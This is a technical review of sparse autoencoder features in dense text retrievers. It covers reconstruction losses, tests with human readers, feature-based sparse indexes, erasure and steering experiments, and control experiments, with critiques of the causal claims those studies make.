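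| | Error | MRR@10, MS MARCO | nDCG@10, TREC 2019 | Spearman, TREC 2019 | Intruder accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SimLM | – | 0.411 | 0.714 | – | – |
| *k* = 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.589 | 0.928 | 0.859 |
| *k* = 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.624 | 0.936 | 0.829 |
| *k* = 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.640 | 0.949 | 0.808 |
| *k* = 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.664 | 0.959 | 0.764 |

More active features preserve more of the ranking, but each feature becomes harder to interpret. With *k* = 32, SimLM loses a fifth of its MRR@10 and drops below the much smaller TAS-B, which scores 0.340. With *k* = 128, it still loses a tenth. Park and colleagues chose the *k* = 32 SAE for labelling and for their tests with people because its features were the easiest to interpret, as measured by the intruder test, although it represents the retriever least accurately.

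Most of the loss is near the top of the ranking. The share of queries with the marked passage in the first thousand results falls only from 0.986 to 0.964 at *k* = 32, and the correlations are also high. The features can separate passages on the right subject from the rest of the collection, but they are worse at choosing among a few strong candidates, which is usually the choice someone wants explained.

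The intruder test is also fairly easy, because a random passage from a collection of 8.8 million is usually unrelated to the other nine. A high score shows that the passages that activate a feature most strongly have something in common, but it gives little information about those that activate it weakly.

TAS-B is somewhat harder to reconstruct than SimLM. On the 2019 queries, its nDCG@10 falls from 0.721 to 0.573 (21 percent) with *k* = 32 and to 0.626 (13 percent) with *k* = 128, compared with losses of 17 and 7 percent for SimLM.

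### Tests with human readers

Park and colleagues then asked six graduate students in machine learning to work with the labels. In the first task, a student saw the labels and activations of the features in one passage and had to find that passage among ten. The students chose correctly in 94.3 percent of 600 cases, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

The nine wrong answers were random passages, which makes the task easy. In the example that the paper prints, the strongest features concern foreheads and penis size. One candidate is a list of questions that starts with curing sunburn on the forehead, while others discuss volcanoes, the calories in pizza and the city of San José. A list of each passage's rarest words would probably do about as well, and perhaps a vocabulary projection would too. Without either comparison, the 94.3 percent shows that the labels identify a passage's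 subject, but not that they do so better than simpler methods. Distractors on the same subject would be a harder test. The feature list in the example also includes labels about llamas and the town of Reston, neither of which comes up in the sunburn passage. (The passage does mention Restylane, a cosmetic filler, so the Reston feature may be responding to the spelling.)

The second task was to predict which of two passages SimLM ranks higher for a query. A student saw the query, both passages and the features of all three texts. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

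| Passage that SimLM ranks higher | Passage that SimLM ranks lower | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| relevant, in the top 1,000 | relevant, in the top 1,000 | 90.3% |
| relevant, in the top 1,000 | relevant, outside the top 1,000 | 93.8% |
| irrelevant, in the top 1,000 | relevant, outside the top 1,000 | 92.1% |

The students could also read the query and both passages, but there was no comparison group that saw the texts without the features. Such a group might do well on the first two kinds of pair. It should do badly on the third, where SimLM ranks the irrelevant passage higher, because readers judging by relevance would pick the other one. The 92.1 percent is therefore the best evidence that the students learned something about SimLM from the feature lists.

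The students may not have needed the labels, though. The lists highlighted the features that a passage shared with the query and gave a number for each, so a student could add up the highlighted numbers without reading the labels. Testing another group on the same lists with the labels removed would show whether the labels helped.

Park and colleagues multiplied each activation by the feature's IDF, so that features active in many passages count for less. SimLM does not use these weighted values. In the passage about the 1960s, weighting changes the feature "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to 0 and the one for historical benchmarks from 0.90 to 5.80. This makes the list far more readable, but drops the definitions feature. The corresponding component of the passage vector may matter little if it is about equally strong in every passage, but if it varies, it can still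 affect SimLM's ranking.

### Features as index terms

If features behave like words, a search engine can index them like words. Park and colleagues built such a system, Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval (CL-SR), which scores a passage with a variant of BM25:

$$s(q,p)=\sum_{i\,\in\,q\cap p} f_q(i)\,f_p(i)\,\text{IDF}_i$$

The sum runs over the features active in both texts. The functions *f* give diminishing returns as an activation grows, as BM25 does for repeated words, and the passage's total activation replaces its length. The "Efficient" version stores at most 24 features per passage from the *k* = 32 SAE, and the "Max" version stores at most 65 from the *k* = 128 SAE.

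Park and colleagues also tested CL-SR on the 988 MS MARCO development queries for which BM25 does not rank the marked passage in its top thousand results. One query is about when the "womb" rises above the pelvis, but the marked passage uses the word "uterus". Both texts activate a feature labelled "Uterine anatomy and health significance", so CL-SR can match them. Park and colleagues compared CL-SR with SPLADE, a neural model that represents each text by weighted vocabulary words, including related words that the text does not contain.

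| System | MRR@10, all 6,980 queries | MRR@10, 988 queries where BM25 fails | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0 | 0.67 GB |
| SPLADE | 0.340 | 0.106 | 2.6 GB |
| CL-SR Efficient | 0.343 | 0.124 | 0.57 GB |
| CL-SR Max | 0.368 | 0.143 | 1.27 GB |
| SimLM | 0.411 | 0.185 | 26.0 GB |

The difficult queries are defined so that BM25 scores zero on them. CL-SR does better on these queries than SPLADE, so its features can connect texts that word matching misses. However, the comparison somewhat favours CL-SR because Park and colleagues left out the stronger versions of SPLADE, which learned from slower teacher models. CL-SR benefits from such a teacher indirectly, since SimLM was trained with a cross-encoder as its teacher.

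CL-SR Max reaches 90 percent of SimLM's MRR@10 on all queries but only 77 percent on the difficult ones, so Park and colleagues are generous in describing the two as on par on difficult queries. The features lose more of SimLM's performance where the query and the passage share few words, which is where an explanation in terms of concepts would be most useful.

CL-SR is also a different ranker from SimLM. The Efficient version scores higher than SimLM with reconstructed vectors at the same *k* (0.343 against 0.328), even though it stores fewer features per passage. The gain must come from the new formula, including the IDF weights, so CL-SR's results show that the features are useful, but not how SimLM uses them.

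### Why shared features are only part of the score

An explanation that lists the features common to a query and a passage suggests that these features produce the score. One can check this by multiplying out the dot product. Let the reconstructed query vector *q̃* have activations *aᵢ* and the reconstructed passage vector *p̃* have activations *cⱼ*:

$$\tilde q=\sum_i a_i d_i+b,\qquad \tilde p=\sum_j c_j d_j+b$$

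$$\tilde q\cdot\tilde p=\sum_i\sum_j a_i c_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)+\sum_i a_i\,(d_i\cdot b)+\sum_j c_j\,(d_j\cdot b)+b\cdot b$$

The double sum pairs every query feature with every passage feature. When *i* = *j*, the query and passage share the feature, and the pair contributes *aᵢcᵢ* because the dot product of a unit-length direction with itself is 1. All other pairs are cross terms, in which a query feature matches a different passage feature to the extent that their directions overlap.

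The remaining terms come from the constant vector *b*. For a given query, the second and last terms are the same for every passage, so they cannot change the order. The third term depends only on the passage, so it gives some passages an advantage whatever the query is. Cosine similarity also divides the whole expression by the lengths of the two vectors.

Suppose two features have directions with a dot product of 0.3, and *b* is zero. The query has activations (2, 0) and the passage has (1, 3). The first feature is active in both and contributes 2 × 1 = 2.0. The second is inactive in the query, so a list of shared features would omit it, but its direction overlaps with the first feature's, which adds 2 × 3 × 0.3 = 1.8. The list therefore accounts for only about half of the total of 3.8.

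Real directions overlap less, but there are many more pairs. A query and a passage with 32 active features each form 1,024 pairs, of which at most 32 match a feature with itself. In Shin and Kim's dictionary for E5, the average cosine between two directions is 0.04. If ten features are shared, all activations equal 1 and every other pair has this average overlap, then the shared features contribute 10 and the cross terms about 41. Actual overlaps vary, and negative ones would cancel some of the positive ones. The average over a whole dictionary also doesn't reliably indicate the overlap between the features active in a particular pair of texts. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that the similarity of two directions doesn't constrain how similarly the features activate. Still, the calculation shows that a small average overlap doesn't by itself justify ignoring the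 cross terms.

An ablation by Park and colleagues gives an idea of how much the cross terms and *b* affect the ranking. They removed the IDF weights from CL-SR and scored passages by the dot product of the activations, which is the sum of *aᵢcᵢ* over the shared features. MRR@10 was 0.274 for the Efficient version and 0.316 for the Max version, compared with 0.328 and 0.371 for the full reconstructed vectors. The shared features alone retain about 85 percent of the reconstruction's performance and 67 to 77 percent of SimLM's. Some of the gap may be due to CL-SR's limit on the number of features per passage rather than the missing cross terms and *b*.

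The split between shared features and cross terms also depends on the dictionary, so the retriever alone doesn't determine how much credit a feature gets. Peng and colleagues discuss features that form a hierarchy, such as "potatoes" and "hash browns", where the narrower feature is active only when the broader one is. If the two directions are perpendicular, and a query activates "potatoes" while a passage activates both features, all with strength 1, then the shared feature contributes 1 to the score and the cross term contributes 0. Another dictionary could subtract the "potatoes" direction from the "hash browns" direction and raise the passage's activation for "potatoes" to 2. The passage vector and the score stay the same, but the shared feature now contributes 2 and the cross term −1.

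#### A failed search

Park and colleagues use shared features to explain why SimLM fails on the query "which pathogen depends on living cells". SimLM ranks a passage about immune responses near the top and leaves the passage marked as correct, which says that viruses need a living host, outside the first thousand. In their account, the query and the wrong passage share a feature about the immune system, while the correct passage has a feature about viruses and host cells that the query lacks.

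The paper's printed activations do not support this explanation. Multiplying the query's value by the passage's value for each shared feature in the printed lists and summing the products gives 29.4 for the wrong passage. The right passage reaches 34.5 from just two features, one for pathogens and one for "living". If two entries with the same label but different feature numbers are really one feature, the wrong passage gets 37.2, still a small lead for a passage ranked so much higher. These values include IDF weights and cover only the strongest features, so they cannot reproduce SimLM's scores. But on this evidence, the failure could just as well come from the cross terms, the weaker features or the part of the vectors that the SAE did not reconstruct.

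### What the features leave out

Writing *e* for the reconstruction error of each vector, the retriever's actual score is

$$\hat q\cdot\hat p=\tilde q\cdot\tilde p+\tilde q\cdot e_p+e_q\cdot\tilde p+e_q\cdot e_p$$

No feature accounts for the last three terms. Replacing SimLM's vectors with their reconstructions removes these terms and lowers MRR@10 by 0.083 with *k* = 32 and by 0.040 with *k* = 128. The reconstruction loss treats errors in all directions alike, but a search depends most on the directions that distinguish the best few candidates from each other, so a small error can harm the ranking disproportionately. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-4. When they replaced one layer's vectors with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

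Some information may affect the score without becoming a readable feature. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens with a document's central message or possible uses, which the text may only imply. They had a language model write a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each training document. They then trained small networks to predict the vectors of these texts from the document's vector, and used an SAE to find features in both the predicted and the original vectors. For a query about Marx's theory of profit and a passage on surplus value, an ordinary SAE found two shared features with vague labels such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while the new method found a shared feature labelled "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

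That label is much more informative, but the feature was active only in the predicted vectors, not in the passage's original one. The retriever never used the predicted vectors to compute the score, so the shared feature describes a connection between the texts that may or may not have influenced the score. Cai and colleagues also erased features from the original vectors to test their influence, which is the kind of evidence needed to show that a feature affected the score.

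Even an SAE with no reconstruction error would describe only the finished vector. Park and colleagues' dictionary for TAS-B might contain a feature that becomes stronger when "snowfall" occurs a second time. That would show that the output encodes the repetition, but not whether head 0.9 detected it or which later layers carried it to the start marker. To find out, an experimenter could restore that head's output, as in activation patching, and record which features of the final vector change along with the score.

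## Changing sparse features and measuring what happens to the score

A feature that a query and a passage share may not have contributed to their score. To check, researchers change the feature in one of the vectors and score the pair again. They have used three edits: amplifying a feature, erasing the directions of several features, and keeping only those directions.

### The three edits

To amplify feature *i*, the experimenter raises its activation in the SAE by an amount δ and decodes the result. The decoder only adds up directions, so this is the same as adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the reconstruction, as O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out. For a passage, the new score follows directly:

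$$\tilde p'=\tilde p+\delta\,d_i,\qquad \hat q\cdot\tilde p'=\hat q\cdot\tilde p+\delta\,(\hat q\cdot d_i)$$

A negative δ suppresses the feature. The experimenter can edit the query vector the same way. In either case, the search uses decoded vectors, which lack whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Erasure and retention start from the retriever's original vector instead. In Xetrieval, Cai and colleagues put the directions of a chosen set of features *S* side by side as the columns of a matrix *W* and compute

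$$\Pi_S(u)=W_S\,(W_S^\top W_S+\lambda I)^{-1}\,W_S^\top u$$

This is the part of a vector *u* that lies in the span of the chosen directions, meaning everything that sums of their multiples can produce. The constant λ is only 10⁻⁶ and keeps the inverse stable when directions nearly coincide. With *b* as the SAE's constant vector, the two edits are

$$p_{\text{erased}}=p-\Pi_S(p-b),\qquad p_{\text{kept}}=b+\Pi_S(p-b)$$

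Cai and colleagues then scale the edited vector to length one and take its cosine with the unchanged query vector. Erasure resembles property removal, except that the directions come from a dictionary instead of a probe and differ between query–passage pairs.

### Steering a search through scientific abstracts

O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on vectors that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produced from 272,000 astronomy abstracts and, separately, from 153,000 computer science abstracts. One language model labelled the features, and another used the labels to predict which abstracts would activate each feature. The median correlation between prediction and activation ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 in astronomy and from 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science.

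Many of the features belong to families, with a general parent and several narrower children. To find these families, O'Neill and colleagues counted how often two features are active in the same abstract, relative to how often one of them is active. They linked the features with the strongest overlaps into a tree, with the more frequent feature of each pair as the parent. One astronomy family on machine learning includes features for Gaussian processes, regression and generative adversarial networks. In astronomy, parents were active together with their children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children were with each other. The hierarchy is much weaker in computer science, where the ratio was 1.2 to 3.5.

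For the steering test, they took 50 literature queries from each field and retrieved ten papers for each query. They then switched off one random feature of the query, switched on another that had been inactive, and searched again. They gave a language model both result lists and asked it to pick which of five features had gained or lost weight. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change.

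Feature edits did better than rewriting. When the edited query vector had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the judge's accuracy was about 20 percent higher with feature edits than with rewriting. In *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, a workshop version of the same work, Ye, O'Neill and colleagues reported an advantage of about 10 percent. Editing a whole family of features at once was about as accurate as editing one feature, but it beat rewriting only when the edit suppressed the family.

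These results support the labels. If moving a query along the direction labelled "Gaussian processes" brings up papers on Gaussian processes, the label fits the direction. The results are much weaker evidence about why the retriever ranked the papers as it did before the edit, partly because the edits were large. If the original query vector has length one and the new direction is perpendicular to it, a cosine of 0.75 between the original and edited queries means adding 0.88 times the direction. In the paper's example features, even the abstracts that express a feature most strongly have activations below 0.4.

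When O'Neill and colleagues passed a strongly edited vector through the SAE again, they found that the edit had also activated related features. They tried adjusting all the activations until the re-encoded vector had the intended pattern, which helped when they switched a feature on but not when they switched one off.

In one of their case studies of steering in E5, Shin and Kim set a feature for industrial safety to zero in a query about updated safety guidelines for machinery operators. The former top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about regulations moved up. Individual cases like this cannot show how reliable the effect is.

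### A dictionary trained to preserve rankings

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, added a second loss to the reconstruction loss so that the SAE would also preserve rankings. For each query they sampled a set *D* of 16 relevant passages and turned the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(q,p)=\frac{e^{q\cdot p}}{\sum_{p'\in D}e^{q\cdot p'}},\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_q\sum_{p\in D}P(q,p)\,\log\frac{P(q,p)}{P(\tilde q,\tilde p)}$$

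The loss is zero when the reconstructed vectors give each passage the same share as the original vectors do, and it grows as the shares diverge. Kang and colleagues trained on MS MARCO with BGE-base, a BERT-sized dense retriever from 2023. They tested search with the reconstructed vectors and with the feature activations alone.

| | MRR, MS MARCO | MRR, datasets from BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original BGE | 0.361 | 0.370 |
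| Reconstructed, *k* = 32 | 0.298 | 0.255 |
| Reconstructed, *k* = 128 | 0.346 | 0.341 |
| Activations only, *k* = 32 | 0.272 | 0.242 |
| Activations only, *k* = 128 | 0.331 | 0.298 |

With 128 active features, the reconstruction loses only 4 percent of BGE's performance on MS MARCO. The new loss improved the activations most, raising their MRR from 0.276 to 0.331. On the BEIR datasets, which the SAE was not trained on, the activations alone lose 19 percent.

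The labels are less convincing than these figures, so individual features may still be hard to interpret even when they preserve the ranking. A passage about the hourly fees of divorce lawyers activates a feature described as "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions". Queries about prisms in eyeglasses, eucalyptus trees and children's coughs all activate the same feature for health, nutrition and disease.

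Kang and colleagues then steered the search in two experiments. In the first, they took the strongest feature of each query and amplified it in the passages marked as relevant to that query. MRR rose with the strength of the edit and reached its maximum of 1.0. In the second, they took the feature most active in each query's relevant passages and amplified it in the query. This also helped at first, but very strong edits made the ranking worse.

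The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the edit uses the relevance labels. Suppose the relevant passage scores 0.60, its best competitor scores 0.75, and the query's dot product with the chosen direction is 0.3. Adding 0.5 times the direction to the relevant passage raises its score by 0.15, which ties the two passages, and adding any more ranks the relevant passage first. With dot-product scoring, adding enough of any direction that has a positive dot product with the query will do the same, whether or not the direction represents anything. Kang and colleagues themselves call the relationship between features and retrieval outcomes correlational and not causal.

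Their tests on ambiguous queries do not use relevance labels and are more informative. For "What is the primary focus of a university education?", amplifying a feature for employment in the query raised the number of job-related passages in the top five from two to three. Amplifying a feature for learning raised the number of passages about learning from three to five. The paper includes ten such tests on BGE and a second retriever, and the count rose in nine of them. But some results strayed from the question. When the query asked what shapes consumers' decisions about eyewear, amplifying a feature for vision brought up a passage about the best time of day for an eye test.

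### Xetrieval's erasure test

Cai and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments. They tested E5-large on seven datasets: BRIGHT (questions that require reasoning), Natural Questions, MuTual (dialogue), TREC-NEWS, Signal-1M (tweets), Robust04 (news) and ArguAna (arguments). Xetrieval looks for features that the query shares with the passage's original vector or with at least one of the three vectors predicted from that original vector (one each for a summary, a purpose, and questions and answers).

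For each query, Cai and colleagues selected at most four passages from the 32 with the highest scores. They compared Xetrieval with a plain SAE trained only on original vectors. Both methods removed the same number of features. If the plain SAE found eight features shared by the query and the passage, they erased those eight, then erased the eight with the strongest joint activation from Xetrieval's longer list. As a control, they also erased Xetrieval features that were active in the passage but not shared with the query.

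Erasing the shared features lowered the similarity on all seven datasets, and on average Xetrieval's features lowered it more than the plain SAE's. Keeping only the shared features raised the similarity, again more for Xetrieval. Erasing the non-overlapping features raised the similarity, and keeping only those features lowered it.

In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues measured the effect on whole rankings. Using 30 percent of the queries, they scored each feature by how often it was active in both texts of a relevant pair minus how often it was active in both texts of an irrelevant pair. They selected the 256 or 1,024 highest-scoring features, depending on the dataset, and multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 2 in both queries and passages. They then decoded the vectors and searched with the remaining queries. Suppressing the selected features lowered nDCG@10 on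 most datasets. Amplifying them preserved or improved it, while amplifying the same number of other features lowered it.

Signal-1M was the only exception to this pattern. Cai and colleagues suggest that its tweets are so short and varied in subject that no common set of features matters to all of them. The erasure test gave the usual result on Signal-1M, so the exception applies only to this steering experiment.

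### A drop that follows from the formula

Simple geometry predicts most of the erasure results, although they look like causal evidence. For example, with three perpendicular features and *b* set to zero, the query (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the passage (0.6, 0, 0.8) share only the first feature.

| Edit to the passage | Vector before rescaling | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |
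| Erase the shared feature | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0 |
| Keep only the shared feature | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Erase the unshared feature | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Keep only the unshared feature | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0 |

This reproduces the direction of every effect in the erasure test without any retriever, including the reversal in the control. Before rescaling, and with *b* at zero, erasing one direction *d* subtracts (*q*·*d*)(*p*·*d*) from the dot product, just as property removal at the last layer does. If a feature is active in both texts, both factors are usually positive, so the score falls. Erasing a feature the query lacks leaves the dot product unchanged but shortens the passage vector, so rescaling raises the cosine.

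The non-overlapping control rules out the explanation that erasing any active features damages the passage vector and so lowers its score. The arithmetic could still explain the result, because the control consists of exactly the features whose erasure should, by that arithmetic, raise the score.

The comparison with the plain SAE is more useful. Erasing either method's features should lower the score, but the size of the drop estimates how much of the score lies in the span of those features, and the drop is larger for Xetrieval. The same number of features was erased for both methods, so the number erased can't explain the difference. However, the eight Xetrieval features were the strongest from a longer list, while the plain SAE features were all the shared ones it had, including weak ones. The comparison would be fairer if both sets were selected from equally long lists, or if the erased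 spans held equal shares of the passage vector's length.

A larger effect is not always a better explanation, either. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when an experimenter splits an internal state into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if another part has an opposite effect. For a dot product, the sum is exact. For example, if the query is (1, 0) and the passage is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6. The direction halfway between them contributes 0.8, more than the entire score, and the direction perpendicular to it contributes −0.2. The halfway direction has the largest possible effect for this pair only because it mixes the two vectors.

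Tanyel and Ayvaz tested what this means for learned directions in fourteen language models. They trained a single direction in the last state before the output, using a loss that kept falling as the effect grew. On almost all tasks, copying this direction from one run into another changed the output more than copying the whole state. For movie reviews in one small model, the direction's effect was three times as large. When they changed only the loss, so that the target was the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

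Xetrieval's dictionary is less prone to this problem because it is trained for reconstruction rather than for a large effect on the score. But choosing features by joint activation still favours directions close to both vectors, which could explain part of its advantage over the plain SAE.

### Features that were inactive in the passage

Some of the features that Xetrieval erases were never active in the original passage vector, only in a predicted one. Erasing them can still change the score because, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, a zero activation does not make the vector perpendicular to the feature's direction. For example, suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0), another has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the query and passage vectors both equal the second direction. The first feature is inactive in both vectors, and their cosine is 1. Erasing the first direction from the passage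 vector leaves (0, 0.8), which lowers the cosine to 0.8.

In the example, the whole drop comes from the second feature, which overlaps with the first. The same could be true of the passage on surplus value, for which Xetrieval lists three shared features. The surplus-value feature and one about prices and wages were active only in the predicted vectors, while "Capitalist employment and wage labor" was also active in the original vector. The experiment erases the span of the selected features in one step, so the employment feature could account for the entire effect, even though the other two have more specific labels. A sharper test would take the features that were inactive in the original vector and erase only the part of their directions that is perpendicular to every active feature. If the score then stayed the same, the labels of the inactive features would describe the passage correctly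 but not explain its rank.

They also added the query's similarities with the three predicted vectors to the original score, which raised E5-large's average nDCG@10 on the seven datasets from 61.5 to 64.2 on a 100-point scale, and from 31.5 to 37.9 on BRIGHT. The predicted vectors are computed from the original one, so this improvement means the original score was not making full use of the information already in that vector. A feature that appears only in the predicted vectors may therefore reflect information that the original score did not use.

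### Steering decoded vectors

Most steering experiments compare rankings of decoded vectors, which may differ from the rankings that the retriever's original vectors would produce. With a dot product and a fixed query, adding δ*d* changes a passage's score by the same amount whether the experimenter adds it to the reconstruction or to the original vector. However, the starting scores differ, so the same change can reorder the passages differently. Under cosine scoring, the score change can also differ, because the vector's length depends on the reconstruction error, which the decoded vector lacks. Experimenters can avoid both problems by adding the change to the original vector.

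Xetrieval's ranking experiment cannot be interpreted as simply, because it edits both the query and the passage. Doubling a feature's activation in both multiplies its product in the score by four, but only doubles its cross terms with unedited features. This amounts to re-weighting the features using relevance labels. The gains on held-out queries show that the selected features are useful for search, but also imply that the decoded vectors had given them too little weight. The gains are therefore poor evidence that the original ranking depended on these features. The losses after suppression are better support for a causal claim. But the selection favours features that are often active, and suppressing them probably removes more of each vector than suppressing the same number of rare ones would.

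### Directions that are normally dormant

An edit along a single direction can also create an effect that the network does not normally produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it is always zero.

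The hidden units for input 1 are (1, 0, 1). Copying in the values for input 5 along the direction that mixes the first two units equally changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit, which normally carries the signal, still holds 1. The edit used variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

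Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must name the right one of two people. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to carry information about the order of the names. Copying the value along this direction from a sentence with the opposite order reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was 13.5 percent. Copying the entire layer increased the preference by 8 percent, so the layer as a whole was not passing on the signal that the direction seemed to contain.

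Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that in the three-unit network, even the third unit, which does carry the signal, fails the test of removing the ignored part, because its effect shrinks to a fifth. They argue that such cases reveal how the network's representations are arranged. The objection weakens that particular test but not the comparison with the whole layer, which is also the one Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend.

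A retriever's final vector has the same geometry. For the query (0, 1), the passages (1, 2) and (3, 2) both score 2, because they differ only in the first entry, which the query multiplies by zero. Replacing the first passage's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the second's gives (2, 3), which scores 3, whereas copying the whole vector would leave the score at 2.

It is unknown how often SAE features behave like this diagonal. Purely dormant directions are unlikely, because SAE directions have to reconstruct real passages. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem than a feed-forward layer because all updates at a position pass through it. A retriever's output is an even tighter bottleneck, but Tanyel and Ayvaz found their excess effects in that kind of bottleneck. To check whether an edit's effect stays within the range that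 ordinary passages produce, researchers could swap in the feature's value from another real passage and compare the result with swapping the whole vector.

### Editing the output and patching a head

Patching an attention head in TAS-B requires running the later layers again to find the new score. After an edit to the finished vector, only the dot product has to be recomputed, which can be done by hand. Editing the vector lets an experimenter measure how much of a score lies along a direction, but not determine which head put it there.

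Head patching also doesn't require choosing a direction. Chen and colleagues copied the entire output of a head from a run on a real text, so they could not have mixed a disconnected direction with a dormant one inside that head. Their results have other weaknesses, such as depending on the position of the added word.

Editing features inside the encoder would bring the two approaches closer together. With an SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 3 of TAS-B, an experimenter could suppress a feature for repeated words and let the last two layers run. The effect on the score could then no longer be calculated from the scoring formula alone. However, the edit would be more likely to act through a dormant direction than an edit at the output, so the experimenter would also have to copy the whole vector at the same position and compare the two effects.

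## Control experiments for sparse features

Editing a feature shows how much of a score lies along its direction, but that direction comes from a learned dictionary. The feature may reflect the retriever's training, the language model it started from, the texts used to train the SAE, or the way SAEs divide up any set of vectors. Control experiments change one of these and keep the others fixed. Most so far have studied text-generating language models, and only a few have studied retrievers.

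### A search index made from token vectors

Most SAE studies of retrievers start from the finished passage vector. *Latent Terms*, the name of both a May 2026 paper and its method, starts one step earlier, with the last layer's vector for each token. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features, 16 of them active per token, on Contriever, a newer single-vector retriever called Nomic, and GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps one vector per token as ColBERT does. The training texts were ordinary web pages, and the SAEs were trained only for reconstruction, without queries or relevance labels.

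To index a text *x*, the method adds up each feature's activations *z* over all tokens *i* and takes the square root. BM25 then treats the result as a term frequency:

$$w_j(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i z_{ij}},\qquad s(q,p)=\sum_j w_j(q)\,\text{IDF}_j\,\frac{(k_1+1)\,w_j(p)}{w_j(p)+k_1B}$$

The table shows the average nDCG@10 on 15 BEIR datasets. On the same datasets, BM25 over ordinary words reaches 0.419, and SPLADE-v3, a strong version of SPLADE, reaches 0.502.

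| Model | Its own scoring | BM25 over its features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT without retrieval training | – | 0.245 |

Contriever gains the most, but about half of its gain comes from TREC-COVID and Touché, two datasets on which BM25 over words also beats Contriever by a wide margin. The result for Nomic is effectively a tie. The researchers tuned BM25's constants for each dataset. On the 14 datasets where they also report untuned results, the features average 0.536 with tuning and 0.527 without, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own cosine similarity.

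The difference is much larger on LIMIT, a benchmark of simple queries that are easy for word matching but hard for single-vector retrievers. Contriever finds 2.7 percent of the relevant passages in its first 20 results, compared with 51 percent for BM25 over Contriever's features and 95 percent for BM25 over words. Contriever's token vectors therefore hold much of the information these queries need, although its own scores barely use it.

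### Why features can outrank the retriever

Contriever's pooling helps to explain this. Its passage vector is the average of its *n* token vectors, so if the SAE reconstructs each of them well, the passage vector is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_i\tilde h_i=b+\sum_j\Big(\frac1n\sum_i z_{ij}\Big)d_j$$

The inner sum is the total that the index stores for feature *j*, so Contriever's score depends on the same totals. But pooling first compresses 32,768 totals into 768 numbers, where features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. The index avoids this interference by keeping the totals separate. BM25 also gives rare features more weight and corrects for length, which Contriever's dot product does not do explicitly.

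The scoring formula strongly affects retrieval quality. Replacing BM25 with a plain dot product over Nomic's features lowered the average nDCG@10 on five datasets from 0.582 to 0.381. Nomic's own cosine similarity averages 0.580 on these datasets. SPLADE-v3, in contrast, fell from 0.568 with its usual dot product to 0.455 with BM25.

The researchers attribute the contrast to how often features occur. Word frequencies in natural language roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Nomic's features roughly follow the same pattern across the MS MARCO passages, with a group of very common features that resemble stop words. SPLADE's training discourages such dominant entries. BM25's IDF weights suit a vocabulary with many very common and very rare terms, while a dot product lets the common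 ones dominate the score. Some of the common features are still useful. Deleting the most frequent 1 percent lowered nDCG@10 on MS MARCO only from 0.410 to 0.405, but deleting 10 percent lowered it to 0.376.

These results are good evidence that the token vectors contain structure a search engine can use, but poor evidence about how the retriever ranks, because the index reads its vectors at a different point than the retriever does and combines them with a different formula. A feature can therefore be useful in the index and still have little effect on the retriever's own score. The same problem applies to Park and colleagues' CL-SR, though it reads the pooled vector and was less accurate than the retriever it came from.

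### What the plain-BERT control rules out

Contriever started from BERT, so the gap between 0.245 and 0.474 measures what retrieval training added. It shows that an SAE does not produce a good index from just any language model's token vectors.

The study doesn't show that the learned dictionary was necessary, because the researchers did not test a dictionary of random directions or features from a network with random weights. The second control matters because even an untrained network gives different words different vectors. The language model Gemini 3 Pro classed about a third of the features as lexical, such as one for the word "bridge", about 10 percent as narrow concepts, such as buying, and the rest as broad topics, such as archaeology. An SAE could probably find many of the lexical features even in an untrained network.

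BM25 over ordinary words is also a stronger baseline than plain BERT, since it reaches 0.419 without a neural network. Part of Contriever's gain may be word matching that its pooled vector had lost. Adding Contriever's own score to a BM25 score over words would test this. *Latent Terms* acknowledges that its features do not appear to match true combinations of dense and word-based search.

### Dictionaries with random parts

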